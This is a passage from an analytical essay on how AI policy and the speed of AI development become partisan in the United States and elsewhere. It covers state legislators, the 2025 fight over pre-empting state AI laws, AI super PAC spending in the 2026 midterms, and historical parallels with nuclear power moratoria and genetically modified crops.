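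In *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation* (2013), James Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus tested whether such cues can outweigh a good argument. They gave Americans strong or weak arguments about oil drilling and immigration, and told some that the parties were close together and others that they were far apart. People mostly moved towards the stronger argument when the parties seemed close. When the parties seemed far apart, people followed their own party even if its argument was weaker, and they became more confident in their opinions.

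Levendusky and Malhotra, by contrast, found that stories about polarized voters moved readers towards the middle. The results may differ because their readers learned about ordinary people, who give no guidance on which side to take, whereas Druckman's readers learned where their own party stood. If so, a strong case for a conditional law on AI could persuade people only until the parties take opposite sides on it.

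### Four triggers in state legislatures

Elite cues can divide voters only after politicians have taken sides. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) studied how politicians begin to do so. In December 2021 they emailed 7,355 American state legislators about AI, and 129 of them, from 44 states, replied. The researchers also followed four AI regulations through the legislatures of Idaho, Illinois and Colorado between 2019 and 2022.

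In the survey, 65% of legislators wanted to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference between the parties. Given two statements, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans chose the one calling AI's social and ethical risks a major concern over the one calling its benefits tremendous and its risks easy to handle. From the survey and the four cases, Jacobson and colleagues identified four "partisan triggers", features of a proposal that can make legislators vote along party lines.

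**How legislators define the problem.** Idaho's 2019 bill concerned software that estimates whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. The bill's supporters first warned of racial bias, and opponents replied that there was none or that the existing bail system was worse. The Republican sponsor then stressed that nobody could see how the software weighed each factor. The amended bill, which required companies to open their documents to the public, passed unanimously.

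Democrats and Republicans also differ over which policy tools to use. In 2019 Illinois legislators of both parties agreed that employers should tell job applicants, and get their consent, before using AI to analyse video interviews. Two years later an amendment required some employers to report applicants' race to the state. The amendment had no enforcement mechanism, but a small group of Republicans voted against it. In the survey, 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans preferred formal government regulation to lighter oversight.

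Two Colorado bills on AI drew different participants and different levels of Republican support. In 2021, ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed a bill on AI in insurance pricing or asked for radical changes. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, no academics testified, and it passed on a party-line vote. A year later, six academics supported a bill on facial recognition, and only two witnesses opposed it, one of them from the software company Clearview AI. The second bill was stricter, yet more Republicans voted for it.

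A proposal about AI can draw in the regular participants and long-standing party disputes of the policy field it falls under, such as criminal justice. Colorado's facial recognition bill covered schools as well as the police, which helped keep it out of the usual argument about crime. Jacobson and colleagues call the search for a friendlier field "subsystem shopping".

Two of these laws are relevant to conditional positions. Idaho's bill originally allowed the software to be used only if it was proven free of bias. Legislators dropped that requirement partly because they disagreed over the word "bias" and partly because nobody was sure how to test for it. Colorado's facial recognition law paused purchases by police and public schools while a working group developed rules. A conditional pause could therefore attract votes from both parties in 2022.

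The study is limited because about 2% of the legislators replied and all the laws predate ChatGPT. The researchers studied only bills that passed, so they would have missed any trigger strong enough to stop one. The triggers also tend to occur together. Colorado's insurance bill had a dispute about race, an organised industry, no academics and a field in which the parties already disagreed, so nobody can tell which mattered most. Jacobson and colleagues also suspect that some early agreement was a "pseudo-consensus", in which Democrats accepted a weak law as a first step and Republicans accepted it to prevent a stronger one.

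None of their four cases was about the speed of AI development. But describing AI as moving too fast or too slowly is a way to define the problem, and by 2025 legislators had to decide whether that problem was part of an existing dispute between the parties.

### The attempt to bar state AI laws

In the spring of 2025, Republicans in the House of Representatives put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into a large budget bill. Supporters argued that companies couldn't follow fifty sets of rules and that a patchwork would help China. In July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Gage's *AI Factions* lists the amendment's sponsors as Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Susan Collins and Democrats Maria Cantwell and Edward Markey. More than 290 state lawmakers had also opposed the ban. Opponents also included Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders on the left and Steve Bannon, Marjorie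 Taylor Greene and Josh Hawley on the right.

Thom Tillis, a Republican, cast the only vote to keep the ban. Senators were less united than the result suggests, because Ted Cruz, who had championed the ban, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose. Those who did oppose the ban had different reasons. Some wanted to protect children online or musicians from imitation, and others objected to Washington overruling the states. A senator could vote to keep state laws without having an opinion on how fast companies should train new models.

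After members of both parties in Congress voted down a ban on state AI laws, its supporters tried to attach it to the annual defence bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order creating a task force to sue states over their AI laws. By pursuing the ban's aim without Congress, he tied it more closely to his party.

### Rival super PACs

A month after the Senate vote, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backed a new network of super PACs called Leading the Future. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited money on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Fortune (2025) reported that the network had $100 million, would oppose policies that "stifle innovation", and would support friendly politicians in both parties. The network wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest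 general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each.

A rival network, Public First, formed a few months later to support stronger safeguards. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, lead it. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei gave the network $1 million. Anthropic gave far more to Public First's non-profit arm, on the condition that it not spend the money on elections.

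Each network has one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans. The networks' founders evidently did not want AI to become a party issue, since a company that expects both parties to hold power at some point has good reason to maintain good relations with both.

Other groups tied their goals more closely to a party. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that Innovation Council Action, a group backed by David Sacks, planned to score lawmakers on how far they supported Trump's AI agenda. Such a scorecard places every politician on one scale, with support for the president's agenda at the top. The group pledged $100 million, but Gage found in September that the money had not materialised. Tomorrow Together, whose leaders include an alumnus of Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign, wants Democrats to become the party that stands up to the AI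 industry.

The networks fought hardest over a Democratic primary, where party can't explain the result because all the candidates are Democrats. Alex Bores, an author of New York's AI safety law, ran in the state's 12th congressional district. Groups that favoured regulation spent $21.3 million for him, and a Leading the Future affiliate spent $8.2 million against him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, 35% to 39%. The industry network had defeated its target, but Stan notes that Lasher also campaigned on AI safety. Michael Bloomberg also gave about $10 million, apparently for reasons unrelated to AI, to a super PAC that supported Lasher.

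Most voters outside that district probably saw little of the argument. The Arizona Capitol Times (2026) described a library of more than 175 advertisements by AI super PACs, and researchers found that most of them didn't discuss AI. Voters can't learn the labels from advertisements about other subjects, such as the cost of living. Politicians may have learned more from the spending than voters did, because a legislator who sees $8 million spent against a colleague will learn which bills are dangerous to sponsor.

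### Trump's signals in the autumn of 2026

Trump gave Republicans differing cues on AI safety in late 2026. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*). Two weeks later he signed a voluntary accord with AI companies, and on 4 October he announced an AI task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*).

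In his remark about guardrails, Trump loosely accepted limits, provided they did not make the country lose its lead. He had stopped dismissing the risk but still opposed strict rules, so a Republican legislator could quote him for or against an AI safety bill. Zaller's account suggests that Republican voters will divide less neatly while Trump's signals stay mixed, but that they could move quickly if he settled on one message.

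### The midterm results

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) called it by some measures the party's best result since Watergate. Hashim judged that AI had not decided most people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

AI super PACs had spent $72.3 million by 6 November, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a post-election edition of Gage's guide. The industry's side spent $27.9 million and groups that favour regulation spent $44.4 million. Molly White's tracker put the total at $79 million.

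Leading the Future backed Republicans in three competitive general elections and lost all three. The most expensive was the South Carolina Senate race, where it spent $4.8 million, according to press reports. The Democrat there, Annie Andrews, called her opponent "Data Center Darline". The Democrats that Public First backed won, but most of its Republicans lost. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group allied with the industry, backed three Republicans for the Senate, who also lost.

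Sorting the candidates Gage names by party makes the pattern clearer. The table leaves out the safe seats where Leading the Future won.

| Group | Democrats it backed | Republicans it backed |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 1 of 1 won | 0 of 3 won |
| Alliance for a Better Future | none | 0 of 3 won |
| Public First | 4 of 4 won | 1 of 5 won |

Predicting that Democrats would win and Republicans would lose gives the right result for 15 of these 16 candidates, compared with 11 for predicting that candidates backed by the safety side of the AI dispute would win and the others would lose. These races are not a random sample, but they give little reason to credit or blame the money for the results.

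In Florida's 25th district, Leading the Future backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who won, and Public First backed the Republican, Scott Singer. A reader might expect each network to have backed the other party.

Two other groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, spent money against candidates they considered too close to the industry. All ten candidates they targeted lost, including Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, whom both groups targeted. Nine of the ten were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the effect of the swing toward Democrats. That swing can't explain the defeat of the tenth, California Democrat Jimmy Gomez, but one race is weak evidence. A better test would compare the swing against targeted Republicans with the swing against similar Republicans whom no AI group had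 targeted.

A high win rate can mislead too, because a group can achieve one by giving money to favourites. As of June, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had supported had won their primaries, according to CNBC. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, is a model for the AI groups. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) showed that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

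White thinks much of the crypto groups' power over Congress came from lawmakers' fear of them, and that the defeats have weakened that power. Hashim expects the same for Leading the Future. If they are right, the midterms could change how legislators vote on AI even if AI money did not change who won.

### Two labels and six factions

The publication Transformer runs the campaign-finance tracker that Gage used for her totals, which sorts AI super PACs into "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety". According to Transformer's *About This Tracker*, the tracker groups PACs that share funding networks. This is a sensible way to follow money because it shows which groups have the same donors, but it is a poor guide to what the groups believe.

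Neither label mentions speed, but reporters add it. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) described Leading the Future's donors as "pushing rapid AI development", and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) called the industry's groups "pro-acceleration". The network mainly wants one light national law in place of many state laws. That demand concerns who writes the rules and how strict they are, though the donors may well want faster development too.

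Kate Gage directs the Higher Ground Institute, which publishes the guide, and she counts six factions instead of two.

| Faction | Main concern | Part in the midterms | Tracker's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Right | Regulation protects established firms and helps China | Funded Leading the Future | Pro-innovation |
| AI Safety | Advanced AI could be catastrophic | Funded Public First | Pro-safety |
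| AI Populists | Who controls AI | Funded Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Pro-safety |
| MAGA Populists | The power of Big Tech, and harm to children | Turned against data centres | None |
| AI Ethics | Bias and discrimination | Spent nothing on campaigns | None |
| Pragmatists | The wording of bills | Spent nothing on campaigns | None |

Half of the factions have no super PAC money, so they never appear in the tracker. The "pro-safety" label also covers two groups that disagree about what is wrong. AI Safety donors fear the technology itself, and many of them work for companies that build it. AI Populists think most people are open to the technology but object to the few rich people who own it. If a public agency developed AI very quickly under democratic control, the two groups might well take opposite sides.

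Gage's guide to political vocabulary lists four meanings of "safety": preventing extinction, preventing discrimination, protecting children and, among the Tech Right, a pretext for rules that favour big companies. A legislator who promises "AI safety" can therefore please three factions without agreeing with any of them on policy.

Gage's map is one observer's judgement, and someone else might divide the debate into a different number of factions. She also places whole organisations in a single faction even though their members disagree. Her AI Safety faction includes both Anthropic and people who want to shut down frontier development.

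### Data centres

The dispute over data centres, which house the computers that companies use to train and run AI, shows the factions' unusual alliances most clearly. In November, voters in ten states sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Almost 20 of the measures were in Ohio, and the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Many supporters of both parties oppose data centres, mostly because of electricity prices and the effect on the neighbourhood.

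AI Populists and MAGA Populists oppose data centres together. The Tech Right wants more of them, and so do many construction unions, which usually support Democrats but want the jobs. Some AI Populists think it is a mistake to tie AI regulation to a moratorium on data centres.

Blocking enough data centres would slow AI development. Hashim quotes a warning from Goldman Sachs that short-term moratoriums could affect about 45% of the planned expansion of American data centre capacity. But a farmer who votes against a data centre because of the electricity bill may have no view on superintelligence. A reporter who counts that vote as support for deceleration gets the farmer's reason wrong, even though the vote may help slow AI development.

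### Whether speed follows party

There is some evidence that politicians have begun to divide by party. Trump's administration has sued states over AI laws, and his advisers have attacked Amodei. Progressive Democrats have backed Sanders's call for moratoriums. Jacobson and colleagues also conclude that there was less opportunity for cooperation after 2022, as industry lobbyists became better organised and legislators moved from mild measures to stricter ones.

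Each party still has large internal divisions. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) quotes a party insider who called the Democrats "various tribes warring in the dark", and describes several of these groups. Some Democrats want to ban new data centres, while others would allow them in return for benefits to local people. Some want to ban the development of advanced AI, while business-friendly Democrats prefer to pace it. Others would start with rules that most people already accept, such as the disclosure requirements in state laws, and another group wants independent audits and tighter limits on chip exports. Many new members have no settled view.

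Among Republicans, Sacks wants light regulation, but Hawley and Blackburn helped defeat the ban on state laws. In June, Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) still reported a consensus in both parties that Congress should set more rules for AI.

Congress has never voted directly on how fast AI should advance, and the vote on state laws is a poor substitute. The 2021 survey suggests that party predicts legislators' views on some AI questions much better than on others. Of those surveyed, 51% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits, but for self-driving vehicles the figures were 28% and 31%.

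The election could strengthen the link between party and views on the speed of AI development even if nobody changes their mind. Four of the five Republicans whom Public First supported lost, and Leading the Future spent most of its general-election money on safe seats. The Republicans who remain in Congress may therefore owe more to the industry network than to its rival. But Republicans who have just watched colleagues lose may be more willing to disagree with Trump.

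### Britain, the European Union and China

The American labels don't fit British parties well. A Conservative government hosted the 2023 AI Safety Summit and founded the AI Safety Institute, which the Labour government later renamed. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models. Six months after winning the election, the Labour government adopted a plan to build data centres faster and spread the use of AI. Both parties have supported safety work and growth, and the argument has mostly been about when to legislate.

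Centre-left and centre-right members of the European Parliament passed the AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46. The act sets stricter requirements for riskier uses of AI. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying some of those requirements, and politicians argued over whether this would help European companies compete or weaken people's rights. Someone could support the delay because the technical standards were not ready, a reason that has little to do with wanting superintelligence sooner.

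China has no competitive national elections, so candidates can't campaign on the labels and donors can't pay to spread them. Under its 2023 rules on generative AI, officials must give equal weight to development and security, and some companies must pass a security assessment before offering a service to the public. According to the Chinese account of Trump and Xi's talks in Shenzhen in November 2026, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Chinese officials may disagree in private about how fast AI should develop, but foreigners who study them have to infer any disagreement from documents like these.

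## The precedent of nuclear power

In the early 1960s, nuclear power appealed to people across the political spectrum, as Del Pero (2015) shows in *‘We Are All Harrisburg’*. In 1962 Students for a Democratic Society, a left-wing American group, hoped it would help break up "monster cities" into smaller communities. By the late 1970s, President Jimmy Carter was deeply aware that arguments about nuclear power could shatter the Democratic Party. The dispute has lasted long enough to show how media coverage, public opinion and party positions changed, and what happened to a conditional law over fifty years.

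### Seven interpretive packages

In *Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power* (1989), Gamson and Modigliani followed American coverage from the bombing of Hiroshima in 1945 until after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. They examined television news, newsmagazines, editorial cartoons and syndicated opinion columns, concentrating on the weeks after events that made journalists comment, such as President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech in 1953. They looked for interpretive packages, each of which combines a central idea about what is at stake with the arguments and images that usually go with it.

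| Package | Central idea | Usual conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | Nuclear power is part of technological development and economic growth | Build it |
| Energy independence | It frees the country from foreign oil | Build it |
| Soft paths | It belongs to a wasteful, centralised way of life | Save energy and use small renewable sources |
| Public accountability | Companies profit from it and officials fail to control them | Make the industry answer to the public |
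| Not cost effective | It costs more than the alternatives | Stop spending money on it |
| Runaway | People have unleashed something they can no longer control | None, except to expect a heavy price |
| Devil's bargain | The benefits are real, and so is the terrible price to come | Undecided |

The "devil's bargain" and "runaway" views of nuclear power fit neither "for" nor "against". People who see it as a devil's bargain accept the strongest arguments of both sides, while those who see it as a runaway fear it but are too resigned to call for shutting it down.

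Gamson and Modigliani also kept packages separate from positions, because people who share a package can disagree about policy. For example, two people might both distrust electricity companies, but one wants to close the reactors and the other wants to put them under public ownership. A person who objects only to the cost holds a conditional position, and should change their mind if reactors become cheap.

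Until the late 1960s, progress was the only package in the coverage. When a reactor near Detroit partly melted in 1966, the press paid little attention. Yet some people had objected all along. Del Pero describes how residents north of San Francisco stopped a plant at Bodega Bay, where early opponents worried more about the scenery than radiation. *From Hiroshima to Three-Mile-Island*, a thesis that adapts Gamson and Modigliani's method, identifies four packages in the opponents' own rhetoric over the same decades, including devil's bargain. It concludes that the media do not report all of this rhetoric. Researchers who read only national coverage could therefore miss a position that had active supporters.

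In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. *Time* put the reactor on its cover with the headline "Nuclear Nightmare". According to Big Think's *Going Nuclear*, "public accountability" and "runaway" became the main frames for interpreting nuclear power after the accident, and Chernobyl strengthened both. Gamson and Modigliani found that coverage was mixed after Three Mile Island and turned more clearly against nuclear power only after Chernobyl.

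One of the two leading packages after Three Mile Island, "runaway", fitted neither side of the dispute, which is evidence against the idea that a two-sided argument silences all other views. But runaway had an advantage over conditional positions, because a magazine cover can convey dread much more easily than a testing requirement.

### Opinion before and after the accidents

Three Mile Island changed public opinion less than people often assume. Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* reports that opposition had been growing for months before the accident. In an October 1978 Harris poll, 56% of Americans opposed a nuclear plant in their community and 35% favoured one. Another survey repeated the question shortly after the accident and found virtually no change.

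Gamson and Modigliani also thought that people who remembered when the media presented nuclear power only as progress were more likely to be ambivalent about it, while people who had grown up with the later coverage were more often simply opposed. A poll that offers only "favour" and "oppose" would hide that ambivalence.

Opinion has since moved in both directions. Gallup found 62% of Americans in favour of nuclear energy in 2010. In 2016 it found a majority, 54%, opposed for the first time, but by 2025 support had risen back to 61%.

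### The Union of Concerned Scientists

Some of the most influential critics of nuclear power said they would accept reactors that were safe enough. Academics and students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology founded the Union of Concerned Scientists in 1969. In 1971, its members examined the emergency systems that are supposed to flood an overheating reactor core with water. In tests on small models in Idaho, the water had failed to reach the core. The group asked the government to stop issuing operating licences until reactors had safeguards known to work.

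Officials at the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, replied that the models were too unlike a full-size reactor to prove much. After more than a year of hearings, the commission tightened its rules in 1973. In 1975 more than 2,000 scientists signed the group's declaration calling for a drastic reduction in new reactor construction until the industry had solved its safety problems.

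Newspapers often called the group antinuclear, but it describes itself as a safety watchdog that is neither for nor against nuclear power. In 2018 it recommended financial help for some unprofitable reactors, provided they met high safety standards, because it feared that gas plants would replace them. Someone sorting organisations into two camps would have had to move the group from one to the other between 1975 and 2018, although a concern for safety can explain both positions.

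The group's original demand covered equipment but not mistakes by operators, which a successful equipment test could not rule out. In December 1978, government engineers tested emergency cooling in a small working reactor, and it performed better than they had predicted. Three months later, the operators at Three Mile Island misread their instruments and cut back the emergency water.

### Proposition 15

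In June 1976 Californians voted on Proposition 15, which turned such demands into a proposed law. The California Secretary of State's *California Voters Pamphlet* (1976) sets out its three conditions:

- *Liability.* Federal law generally limited compensation for a nuclear accident to $560 million. Either Congress had to remove the limit or the operators had to waive it, and a court had to find that victims would receive full compensation.
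- *Safety.* Comprehensive tests of similar systems in actual operation had to satisfy the state legislature that the plants' safety systems worked.
- *Waste.* The legislature had to find that operators could store or dispose of radioactive waste with no reasonable chance of a harmful escape.

If the liability condition was not met within a year, existing plants could run at no more than 60% of their licensed power. The legislature had until 1981 to confirm the other two conditions by a two-thirds vote in each house. If it didn't, nobody could build new plants, and existing ones would have to cut their output every year until they shut down. Existing plants could apparently return to full power if all the conditions were met later.

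Supporters told voters that Proposition 15 "will not shut down nuclear power plants", because only the legislature could do that, and only if the industry failed to do its job safely. Opponents said it would shut down every plant in the state, and each side's argument was signed by a Nobel laureate.

Both campaigns left out something important. Supporters didn't mention that their assurance depended on the legislature acting, since the plants would have wound down if it had done nothing. Opponents complained that Congress would have to repeal a law it had just extended for ten years, but didn't mention that operators could waive the liability limit instead. Opponents did have good reason to doubt that any operator would. Supporters themselves cited a government estimate that an accident could cause $17 billion in property damage, about thirty times the limit.

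The opponents also pointed out that 14 of the state's 120 legislators could ban nuclear energy. California's senate has 40 members, so a two-thirds vote takes 27, and 14 senators can block it. The condition therefore required much broader agreement than an ordinary law, and a minority could keep it unmet whatever the tests showed.

Opponents who suspected that the conditions were a pretext were right about some supporters, who would have opposed nuclear power even if it had met the conditions. *Special Report*, a newspaper article from the campaign, quotes one who said that "even if nuclear plants were completely safe", the country would need a police state to guard the plutonium. Other supporters wanted both to delay new reactors and to make companies settle doubts about their safety, and Brown, FitzGerald and colleagues (1976) wrote the pamphlet *Nuclear Power* for a campaign with those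 aims.

Voters rejected Proposition 15 by about two to one. *California's Proposition 15*, an analysis by Pacific Gas and Electric, which was building a nuclear plant at the time, concluded that voters had found the measure too drastic. The campaign against the measure had stressed higher costs, lost jobs and the closure of existing plants.

The best evidence suggests that the utilities won because most voters already supported nuclear power, not because the utilities presented a condition as a ban. *Evaluating nuclear power* (Hensler and Hensler, 1979), the final report of a RAND study, reports a two-stage survey of more than 1,000 adults. It found that two-thirds of the public supported continued nuclear development and voted accordingly. Most respondents knew very little about nuclear plants, and how much they knew had almost nothing to do with whether they liked them. Opponents mainly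 thought that nuclear power was risky. People who already thought reactors were safe had little reason to risk closing them, however either campaign described the measure.

Both descriptions of Proposition 15 have persisted since the campaign. *Voter attitudes on the 1976 California nuclear initiative*, a post-election study, describes the measure as a call for stricter regulation, while Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 15, Nuclear Power Plant Initiative (June 1976)* states that a yes vote supported prohibiting new plants.

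### California's conditional moratorium

Days before the vote, California's legislature had passed milder conditions of its own, which applied only to new plants and did not mention liability. The state could not approve a new plant until its energy commission found that the federal government had approved a demonstrated way to permanently dispose of high-level nuclear waste. Plants that needed their fuel reprocessed also had to wait for an approved way to do that. These conditions became law in the same month that voters rejected the stricter ones in the referendum.

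Pacific Gas and Electric challenged the moratorium, and the case reached the US Supreme Court. The court ruled in 1983 that only the federal government may decide whether a reactor is safe, but a state may decide whether it makes economic sense, as summarised in the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *AB 2647* (2026). It upheld the law because, without a disposal site, nobody could estimate what the waste would eventually cost. California could therefore defend the moratorium on economic grounds, even though many supporters cared mostly about safety.

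The energy commission has never found that the waste condition is met. Federal law required the government to begin accepting used fuel by 1998, but its planned repository at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, never opened. At a hearing in June 2026, two California Democrats in Congress complained that their colleagues were still avoiding the problem, according to E&E News' *California Dems push Congress on nuclear waste* (2026).

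AI has given California legislators a new reason to reconsider the state's nuclear moratorium. Bloomberg Government's *California Reconsiders Nuclear Amid AI Power Supply Crunch* (2026) describes a bill, introduced in February by a Democrat and a Republican, that would have exempted reactor designs licensed by the federal government since 2005. Days before the bill's first hearing, its sponsors replaced the exemption with a study. GovBuddy's *Assembly Bill No. 2647* (2026) records that the final version passed the Assembly by 71 votes to 1 and became law on 30 September. The moratorium remains in force, although state law also declares a policy of encouraging nuclear energy "wherever feasible".

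### A condition that is never met

After fifty years, California's condition on new nuclear plants may amount to a ban. In New Jersey, a 1973 law required new plants to have a waste disposal plan that followed federal standards. The office of Governor Mikie Sherrill, a Democrat, called this "an outdated standard that cannot be met", according to Bloomberg Government's *NJ Opens Door to Nuclear, as NY Lawmakers Weigh Hitting Pause*. Sherrill signed a repeal in 2026, and state officials may now approve a plant if its waste will be stored safely. New plants can meet this condition right away because American plants already store their waste safely.

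Disposal is difficult but physically possible. Finland has built a deep repository for used fuel, and the US government has buried some military waste in New Mexico since 1999. The main obstacle in the United States is that Congress hasn't chosen a site where it can get a repository built. A utility that wants to build in California can't remove that obstacle, however good its reactor is, so for the utility the state's law has worked as a ban.

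Legislators in 1976 could sincerely have expected a shorter wait. If the condition had a 5% chance of being met each year, the chance that it would still be unmet after fifty years would be 0.95^50, or about 8%. With a 1% chance each year, it would be about 61%. The long wait therefore suggests that the yearly chance was very low, but that was much harder to know in 1976, when the federal government was promising a solution.

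The motives of the law's defenders also matter. Haakon Williams, who runs the Committee to Bridge the Gap, which opposed the 2026 bill, said that the moratorium may be lifted once there is a way to dispose of the waste, according to the news site Davis Vanguard (2026). If Congress opened a repository and he then demanded something else, critics could fairly say that he had wanted a ban all along. Until a repository opens, nobody can tell sincere supporters of the condition from people who support it because they expect it never to be met.

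The law may also have prevented less than its critics think. In 1978 it helped stop one large project, the Sundesert plant near Blythe, but American utilities were also giving up on new reactors in states without such a law.

### How the parties divided

Richard Nixon and Gerald Ford, both Republicans, promoted nuclear power in the 1970s, and Ford wanted 200 plants in operation within a decade. Del Pero describes a split among Democrats, with environmental groups, California's governor Jerry Brown and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader criticising nuclear power, and Senator Henry Jackson and trade union leaders supporting it. Carter, who had trained in nuclear engineering, sympathised more with the critics, partly because he worried that new types of reactor would make it easier to build bombs. Over time nuclear power became a mostly Republican cause, although many Democrats continued to support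 it.

Politicians have since moved closer together. In 2024 the US Senate voted 88 to 2 for a law to speed up the licensing of new reactors. Kaufman reports in *New Jersey becomes second state this year to lift its nuclear moratorium* that New Jersey was the sixth state in a decade to fully repeal its moratorium. In New York the disagreement is among Democrats, some of whom want a new moratorium while the governor, Kathy Hochul, favours building reactors.

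The gap between ordinary Republicans and Democrats on nuclear power has not clearly narrowed. The Pew Research Center found that support for more nuclear plants rose from 43% in 2020 to 59% in 2025. Support rose from 53% to 69% among Republicans and from 37% to 52% among Democrats, so the gap was 16 points in 2020 and 17 points in 2025. In *Using consensus messaging and social identity to influence perceptions about nuclear power*, Bullock and Courtel still describe the lack of support among Democrats as an obstacle to expansion.

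Parties can therefore become less rigid about a technology even if the gap between their voters doesn't narrow. A Democratic governor can now support nuclear power knowing that about half of the party's voters agree. Rising demand for electricity probably helped, as did climate change, which gave environmentalists a reason to value reactors that they didn't have in 1976.

### Why the industry stalled

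Many people in the industry blamed its decline on activists and journalists. Soon after Three Mile Island, Cohen and Lichter argued in *Nuclear Power* that "nonexperts" had taken over decisions that professionals once made, although most scientific experts still supported nuclear energy. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that a 13-year study by Lichter's research centre had found a "predominantly negative spin" in major news coverage.

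The timing does not fit this explanation well. Leonard Rifas noted in 2007 that for more than three decades, every new commercial nuclear project in the United States had been cancelled. Orders had therefore begun to fail by the mid-1970s, while most Americans still supported nuclear power and years before the Three Mile Island accident.

The economics had changed by then. American electricity use grew by about 7% a year until 1973, and by less than half that rate in the following decade. Demand doubles in ten years at 7% annual growth, but rises by only 34% at 3%. A utility that had ordered enough plants for 7% growth would have ended up with far too many when growth slowed. Utilities also cancelled coal plants in those years, even though coal did not provoke the same fears as nuclear power.

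Interest rates also rose, which raised the cost of projects that take years to build. The table shows what a utility would owe when a reactor opens if it borrowed the full $1 billion construction cost in equal yearly amounts.

| Interest rate | Built in 10 years | Built in 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | $1.40 billion | $1.64 billion |
| 12% | $1.97 billion | $2.78 billion |

Five years of delay add about $250 million to the debt at the lower interest rate and about $820 million at the higher one. Such expensive delays make it hard to separate the economics from the politics. Del Pero describes how opponents used lawsuits and permit hearings to postpone plants, and Rifas argues that the movement won tighter regulations, which raised costs. A lawsuit that a utility could have survived in 1965 might have ruined the project in 1980. Builders also caused some of the delays.

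Lanouette's *Nuclear Power in America* reports that by the mid-1980s, the Shoreham plant in New York had taken 12 years and cost $4.2 billion, and California's Diablo Canyon had taken 17 years and cost $5.6 billion. Other countries kept building nuclear plants. France also had substantial antinuclear groups, but its central government gave them few opportunities to block a plant. Opponents' access to courts and hearings seems to have mattered more than how many people they persuaded.

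Costs, interest rates and weaker demand probably explain most of the stall in nuclear power, and opponents made it worse by causing delays. Negative coverage may have encouraged legislators to tighten the rules, but it was probably not the main cause of the stall, because orders stopped coming in first.

### What carries over to AI

People who want AI to slow down could make the same mistake about causes as the nuclear industry's defenders. AI companies also spend enormous sums before they know how much customers will pay. If investors lost patience or borrowing became expensive, development might slow for reasons unrelated to campaigning, and both "doomers" and their opponents would be tempted to credit the campaigners.

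Under a conditional AI law, a developer could write a safety plan or submit a model for testing, but it couldn't produce a scientific consensus by itself, just as a California utility can't open a waste repository. The Statement on Superintelligence makes such a consensus a condition, and its signatories may think the danger requires it. They should still expect opponents to call the condition a ban, and could respond by stating in advance what evidence would satisfy them.

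*Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots* uses the nuclear accident to examine how people might respond to a serious but non-catastrophic AI accident. It argues that the public successfully demanded legislation after Three Mile Island. The comparison is useful, but the polls suggest that an accident may strengthen existing opinions more than it creates new ones.

The biggest difference between the two technologies is that AI is harder to stop. A reactor stays in one place and needs a licence to operate, so a state could enforce a moratorium by refusing to issue one. AI companies release new models every few months, and people can copy a published model anywhere in the world. Californians could also buy electricity from other sources if no new reactors were built, and they lost little if France built more. Advocates of fast AI development think falling behind a rival would be far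 more dangerous, so they have an objection to a conditional pause that the utilities never had.

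## The precedent of genetically modified crops

In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could make hamster cells grow uncontrollably, and a colleague telephoned Berg, alarmed that it might cause cancer in people. Berg dropped the experiment a few months later, as Cobb (2025) recounts in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*. In 1974 he led a committee that asked scientists everywhere to stop some experiments of this kind. The pause lasted seven months and ended with an agreement on conditions for resuming the work. In the 1990s, when companies began to sell genetically modified (GM) crops in Europe, the argument over the same basic technology became a two-sided contest that lasted decades.

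### The pause of 1974 and the Asilomar meeting

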